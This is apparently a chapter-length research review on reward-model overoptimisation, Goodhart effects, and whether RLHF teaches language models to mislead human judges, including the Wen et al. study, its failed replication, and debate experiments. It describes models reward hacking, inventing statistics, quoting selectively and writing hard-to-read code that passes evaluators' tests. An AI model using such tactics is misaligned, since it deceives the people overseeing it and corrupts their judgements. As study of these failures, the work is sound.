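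Judging may also get harder as models improve. Two raters agreed 71 per cent of the time when comparing summaries from the larger imitation model, but only 60 per cent for the feedback-trained model of the same size. The 60 per cent figure has a standard error of about 6 points, and two good summaries are harder to choose between than a good one and a bad one. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead of choosing the better summary, because people who disagree about which flaw is worst can still agree that both flaws are real.

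None of this helps if nobody involved can recognise the flaw. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that anyone can catch an inaccurate news summary by reading the article, and they hoped AI systems could eventually help people evaluate harder work. If the text had been a long technical report on a subject the researchers didn't know, they could have trained the raters just as carefully and reached the same 77 per cent agreement while everyone missed the same errors.

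## A model in place of the human judge: measuring overoptimisation

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, raters at first liked the summaries more as optimisation increased, then less. Measuring this curve precisely takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also at OpenAI, avoided the expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of human judges.

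### The gold model and the proxies

The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their "gold" reward model, defining its scores as the true quality of an answer. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

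They optimised with reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. A larger n means stronger selection.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers and a description of a tornado from 100. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

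### How far selection moves the answers

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives it exactly. Rank all the answers the policy might give by their proxy scores, and let u be the share that score below a particular answer. Keeping the best of n makes that answer n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 10, the top answer becomes 10 times as likely and one in the middle about 50 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that survive selection gives

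KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). For n = 60,000, it is about 10 nats, so drawing sixty times as many answers adds only about 4 nats.

The researchers plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. Two curves fitted the results:

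- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score. The coefficient α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they diminish, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the highest score, but it is the value of d at the peak.) By d = α/β, twice as far out, the gains are gone.

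With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for round numbers, the best-of-n curve runs as follows:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first 10 answers bring most of the benefit. Going from 147 answers to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and makes the result worse.

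The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a score of 1.36, and the score is back to zero by d = 7.4. The curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000.

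Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement as best-of-n sampling, and the same deterioration, at a far larger KL divergence. A policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to reward, so KL is useful for tracking how far one method has gone but not for comparing how hard two methods have optimised.

### Larger proxies, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Developers could therefore, in principle, predict how much optimisation a larger proxy would withstand.

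More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training it on 8,000 different comparisons improved the score substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

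√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. On this account the allowance should grow with log M. A smaller allowance wastes what the comparisons could teach, and a larger one invites overoptimisation. Data also brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so multiplies the gain by only about 1.4.

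They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the peak scores closely, explaining 99.2 per cent of the variation for their smallest proxy. But a formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for the exact form is weak. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty did not change the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, so it worked like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

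Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose they divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model at each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, using two rounds instead of one raises the score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula can't hold for every number of rounds, since the score would then improve without limit as k grows. The formula also leaves the α part of the curve unchanged, so any loss built into α remains.

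### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Let X be an answer's real quality, Z an independent error, and X̂ = X + Z the proxy score. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

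The last fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. If quality and error have equal variances, it is one half, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is real.

The fraction stays above zero however large the error. If this error were the only problem, a higher proxy score would always mean higher expected quality, and the gold curve would never turn down. It does turn down, so Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause. They attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

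Quality can also fall because the proxy leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources, in which the proxy counts only some of the attributes. In their main example, the attributes of a website's recommendations are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only the first two.

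Suppose the site begins with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimising the proxy moves resources towards revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the best possible. But the proxy score keeps rising as more resources move, and it peaks with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

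Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a general result. Suppose that, for every level of value, the feasible states at or above it all lie within finite bounds. Then completely optimising a proxy that omits an attribute will end below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the website example, the omitted attribute can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. They show that updating the proxy as resources shift can avoid the problem. Fresh comparisons in RLHF update the proxy in roughly this way.

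*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that rewards everything of value but also gives a small reward for an intermediate step. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, after which the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The reward for the intermediate step is a twentieth as large, but the agent can stay there and collect it continually, so it earns more on average by never reaching the goal. This is more of a danger for agents on long tasks than for models that give single answers.

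### Errors with heavy tails

The regressional formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero.

Suppose one answer in a billion earns more than 1,000 points because of an error in the reward model. If a policy gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, they add about 10 points to the average reward, and the other 99 per cent of its answers needn't improve at all. The KL cost depends on the tail:

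| Chance that a reward exceeds x | KL cost of adding 10 points with rewards above 1,000 | With rewards above 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−x) (light tail) | about 10 | about 10 |

When errors in the reward have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by producing outputs with rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the KL penalty prevents this failure, and quality improves without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided quality has no upper bound.

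The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked at two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring text found a string that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for a chat model's answers. Producing that string 1 per cent of the time would raise the average by only about 0.02 and would add 13 nats of KL divergence.

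If real reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers correctly but make large mistakes about middling ones. Middling answers would then get the highest scores, even though the model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

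### Reward-model ensembles and other remedies

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, including a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and found the same rise and fall. They also ran a version in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

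Their remedy was to train five proxies on the same data, with different random starting values and the data in a different order. They then combined the five scores in three ways. The simplest takes the mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so that answers on which the proxies disagree lose reward. The choice matters when one proxy has a flaw:

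| Scores from the five proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks the first answer higher because one proxy gave it a very high score, while the two cautious methods rank the second higher. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation even when some labels were wrong, but the mean did overoptimise in that case. Final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy.

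In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone only reduced overoptimisation, and preventing it took a small KL penalty as well. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty works like early stopping, since keeping a policy close to its starting point limits its gains as well as its losses.

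An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues' five proxies learned from the same labels, so an error common in the labels would appear in all five. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues with a more guarded conclusion in its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another remedy, HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best amount of selection, such as the best n in best-of-n sampling, so that developers can stop near the peak in quality. The paper describes the rise and fall in quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n sampling. Whether quality falls must depend on how the reward model errs, because quality keeps rising when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

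*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which differ between hacking and ordinary answers, and letting it adapt as the policy changes.

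Overoptimisation also occurs in training methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When limits on KL were weak, most runs performed best after seeing a quarter of the training data.

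Gao and colleagues had some weak evidence that proxies which predict held-out comparisons equally well are equally robust to optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a judge is for training. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge was also more useful for training policies partway through its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2 per cent, than later, when it was 82.3 per cent.

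### Larger policies did not overoptimise more

According to the wider argument, more capable policies gain more from influencing their judge. Gao and colleagues tested part of this by optimising policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. The larger policy gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

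The researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimise substantially faster. But it exploited even a proxy with only 12 million parameters, 1/500 of its own size, no more than the smaller policy did. Anyone who expects exploitation to grow steadily with ability needs to explain this result.

Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later experiments have given mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised most, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In DPO, though, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a better reward model, and the effects of policy size and reward model quality are hard to separate.

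*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. The same weak model checked all three policies' answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models then reviewed the criteria it had newly credited. The panel gave the larger policies higher marks, and the share of wrongly credited criteria grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

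Raychev and colleagues found some support for the wider argument. When they trained policies with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest policy still reached the highest peak, so a developer who stopped training in time would have preferred it. With a judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies simply earned higher gold ratings.

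*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policy size had an effect under some conditions but not others. It also notes that comparing two sizes can't rule out a sudden threshold, like those Pan and colleagues found in traffic and other simulators. Within one family of judge models, weaker judges tended to be hacked sooner.

Together, these experiments give little reason to think that larger policies reliably exploit a fixed reward model more than smaller policies do. They provide much less evidence about a policy that works out what its judge will miss, because Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to do this.

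The experiment also leaves out judge error, because the gold model's score stands for both the human judgement H and the real quality Q. H − Q is therefore zero by definition, and the whole measured gap is reward-model error. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand as an example of judge error.

The gold model made mistakes. From 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes, the proxy picked one that began "A pothole is a structural vulnerability". The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, "A sponge", so by the paper's measure the policy's answer had improved.

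Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their settings, where 94 per cent of the policy's stories opened with the same line when its gold-model score was highest. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so its scores couldn't reflect that hundreds of others began the same way. A human rater given the same pairs would notice the repetition only by remembering earlier pairs.

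## Wrong answers that convince readers: an experiment and its failed replication

Gao and colleagues' experiment left out judge error. Measuring it requires human judges and an answer key, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with RLHF on two tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, then had people check the models' answers without seeing the key.

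*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that people approved more of the models' answers after training, although hardly any more of the answers were correct. It called this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because the researchers hadn't instructed the models to mislead anyone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in one of the two tasks, the model had seen too little text to answer most of the questions.

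### Two tasks with an answer key

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were right. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

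The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and check the outputs. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on debate. They trained the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and pick the better of two models' answers.

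The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated human checking. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. Verdicts based on the full set of tests correlated with people's at only 0.49.

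The models had about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first taught them to imitate good examples, then trained them on these rewards with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage on the screen. For the programming task, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They had started with 45 recruits for reading and 20 for programming, then used a trial to remove anyone careless, dishonest or inclined to agree blindly with the model. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

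### More approval, but not more right answers

The evaluators judged both versions of each model on 250 questions. The table gives changes in percentage points, and an arrow separates the figures before and after RLHF:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
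| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52 per cent to about 50, the rate expected from guessing between two options. After training on the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed (the researchers counted "not sure" as disapproval).

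The last row of the table is the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of easy and hard questions can't explain the rise. Their abstract gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, a wrong answer became 59% more likely to win approval in the reading task and 62% more likely in programming. Gizmodo understated the result when it reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer.

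In Wen and colleagues' results for the general reward, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approval rose by 9.4 points and mistaken verdicts by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8. These changes are consistent only if approved wrong answers rose by 9.3 points, as a share of all answers, and approved right answers by 0.1.

The evaluators did worse even though they put in at least as much effort. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The rise in errors was also widespread, with between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, making more mistakes after the model was trained. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

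### How the wrong answers won people over

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators sometimes found the untrained version's evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics to support the wrong option, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

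The trained model was also better at quoting real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story that seemed to support this answer. An evaluator who checked such quotations would find them in the passage, and would need to read more of it than three minutes allows to catch the mistake.

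Other changes made the arguments harder to fault. The untrained model's arguments sometimes supported one option and then the other, which revealed its mistakes. The trained model's arguments supported the same option throughout, and their logical errors were subtler.

In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job). For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.1 per cent of the APPS tests, and its clear structure let an evaluator see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6 per cent, but the evaluator couldn't follow it and instead wrote three tests, all of which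 the program passed.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the evaluators' tests were also simple. A program can pass both even if the model has learned nothing about the evaluators.

They also tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing scores 50, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. But it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

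### Training on right answers

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward. The reading model earned it only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. People then judged answers to 160 questions chosen at random from the original 250. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

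The control shows that the training procedure could improve the models when the reward was right. It is less informative about what made the arguments persuasive. On the reading task, the perfect reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not encourage the model to argue well for any answer. Its explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "not sure". Some of the drop in false positives may therefore have come from poor arguments in general. The programming control is easier to interpret, because rewarding a model for passing all the tests encourages the same kind of work as rewarding it for passing two.

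### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the original code, their trained models chose the same letter in about 98 per cent of answers. Some models favoured A and others B. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

They traced this to how much of each story the code supplied. The code gave the policy at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because the Llama 2 model in the experiment could take in only 4,096 tokens, but 482 was far below that limit. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6 per cent of the training questions and 86.4 per cent of the validation questions. These figures are a model's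 estimates, though GPT-4o answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would have scored about 56 per cent. The starting model already scored about 52 per cent, so honest effort could add only about four points, unless the wording of the options gave the answer away.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the options and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. They couldn't check quotations, so an invented one could get as high a reward as a real one. Training could still teach the policy to write plausible arguments, because these reward models could detect plausibility.

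An appendix in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, so Chandna and colleagues aren't quite right that the paper mentions none of this. But the same list also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could reasonably have taken the omission for shorthand.

### Full stories and a newer model

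Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. They then made three changes:

- Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
- New prompts told the policy to reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model to look for evidence and to distrust unverified quotations.

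Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model's had fallen from about 52 to about 50. Reward and accuracy increased together, so the sign of reward hacking had disappeared.

The new model and prompts, rather than the full stories, might have caused this. To check, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories for the policy and no story for the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the full stories clearly mattered for learning the task. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, and they concluded that the hacking had already gone without the full stories.

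This result is hard to interpret because they didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, so either might have made the difference. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, since a new model or a modest change of prompt was enough to make it disappear. But the result also weakens their claim that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text, because the text was still missing when the hacking stopped.

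Whether the reward hacking stopped depends on how it is defined. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues looked for approval that rose out of proportion to correctness. A run in which reward rises and accuracy stays near chance could therefore count as reward hacking under the second definition, though not under the first. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, less than the sampling error of about 3 points expected with 250 questions. The original and the replication may therefore differ less than they seem to, but testing this would require human evaluators.

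Chandna and colleagues did not use human evaluators. They argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so it was enough to show that the first step had failed. They also didn't rerun training with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why it would avoid the problem, since it too was trained without the stories. Each run with full stories used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which was expensive for an academic budget.

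Chandna and colleagues examined the training code for the programming task but did not repeat the training. The code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35 per cent of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, which were one of the things that misled the evaluators. Most of the descriptions were complete, so the cuts are a much smaller problem here than in the reading task.

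### The reply

Wen's team had discussed the findings with the critics before publication and wrote a reply. They say they used weak reward models deliberately, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and a reward model without access to the article imitates that realistic supervision. They add that judges in earlier experiments on the same reading task couldn't see the full text either.

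The team replied about the shortened stories by pointing out that popular training software often cuts long inputs. The biggest AI companies may have the computing power to avoid this, but many others don't. The team also stands by the word "unintended" because, although they built flaws into the rewards, they did not tell the models to deceive people or directly reward them for doing so. They now describe the work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a problem so that they can study it.

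An experiment on judge error has to limit what the judge can check, so using a weak judge is reasonable. But the reward model could check much less than the human evaluators it stood for, who had the passage in front of them for three minutes. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

The defence of the shortened stories is weaker. A judge's lack of time doesn't imply that the writer would lack information. A company that asks a model about a document will normally give it the document, even when the customer has no time to read it. Software commonly cuts inputs, which explains how the problem arose but doesn't make the set-up a good model of careful training.

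The reply also describes a different experiment from the one in the paper. Wen and colleagues had presented their work as a study of "standard, innocuous practices", in contrast with earlier work that induced misleading behaviour on purpose. A model organism can show that such behaviour is possible, but the paper's main claim was that it happens in ordinary training.

### What survives

Readers who could consult the passage approved far more wrong answers after the models were trained than before, and no flaw in the training code changes that measurement. The models never trained against these readers but learned to satisfy a reward model that couldn't see the story, and their arguments still persuaded people who could see it. This supports the premise that judges' mistakes are systematic, because random mistakes could hardly have carried over from one judge to another.

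The critique removes the support for Wen and colleagues' explanation of the result. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri helped to supervise, argues that a claim about how a model behaves needs different evidence from a claim about what caused the behaviour. It calls for researchers to vary their design choices and run controls that could rule out simpler explanations. By that standard, there is good evidence that people were misled on the reading task, but not that standard RLHF caused it. The model usually couldn't know the answer, so it had little to learn except how to argue.

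This may also explain why the probe failed. A probe might distinguish a model that conceals an answer it knows from one that is being honest, but a model that is guessing has no knowledge of the right answer for a probe to find.

The reading experiment is an extreme case of a task that is too hard for the policy, since for most questions no amount of effort would have produced a reliable answer. It gives no information about the other situation in which appearance pays, where a capable policy knows the answer and its judge doesn't. The two teams' reading experiments with the general reward model covered only two of the four possible combinations:

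| | Policy sees only part of the story | Policy sees the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model sees no story | Original: accuracy about 52% → 50%. With the newer model and prompts: accuracy near chance | Not tried |
| Reward model sees the whole story | Not tried | Accuracy 49% → 72% |

The top right cell matters most for the wider argument. A policy there could find the right answer but would not be directly rewarded for it. It might still learn to be accurate if true answers are easier to argue for. Debate experiments on the same reading task address whether they are. Or it might learn that a good argument for either option scores equally well, and stop reading the story.

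The programming result comes closer to this situation. The model could see most problems in full, and in the control, where every test counted, it learned to write more correct programs. When only the two simplest tests counted, correctness barely changed, while approval rose by 14.3 points. The model could have done somewhat better work, but this would have earned no extra reward. This matches the expected effect of a judge's limit, although the limit here was a rule the researchers wrote to resemble human checking.

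Neither task shows whether the problem grows with ability, because Wen and colleagues trained models of only one size and didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators. They also asked evaluators only whether an answer was correct, and note that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study. The nearest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF on three benchmarks. After training, more than 80 per cent of answers received the top rating, which the paper describes as a 48 per cent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). These results fit Wen and colleagues' observations about persuasive arguments, but *Machine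 Bullshit* counted misleading phrases instead of measuring how many readers believed a wrong answer.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, where the approval came from users rather than paid annotators. They object that this experiment can't show how often, or how strongly, models act on that incentive in ordinary training.

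## Judging text beyond the reader's own knowledge

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved many wrong answers about a story even though they could read the story themselves. In other experiments on the same collection of stories, the judges couldn't see the text and had to rely on advisers who had read it and might be lying. These experiments test more directly whether persuading someone is easier than being right, because the judges had little to check a lie against.

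### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to take turns as advisers and judges. The judge saw a question about a story and two possible answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, chosen at random, and the judge could ask questions. In debate, two advisers argued for opposite answers and could attack each other's claims. Advisers could quote short extracts from the story, which the software highlighted to show the judge they were genuine.

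Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and the researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 92.5 per cent because some questions were ambiguous. Judges did better in debates despite seeing less of the story, an average of 3.5 per cent compared with 5.8 per cent in consultancies.

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. When judges of debates reached the wrong verdict, the most common problem was that the honest debater had missed a useful passage.

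Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 became the adviser. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so they gained little from hearing an opponent. In its consultancies, judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the models better advocates. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and used a model to pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. The figures are the percentages of right answers:

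| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two advisers debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the stories to score at least 89 per cent on these questions. Debate therefore recovered most of the accuracy that human judges lost by not having the text.

### What happens as advisers become more persuasive

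Let T be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes, and F the share of dishonest ones. If half of the consultants are honest, then

accuracy = ½ · T + ½ · (1 − F) = ½ + ½ · (T − F)

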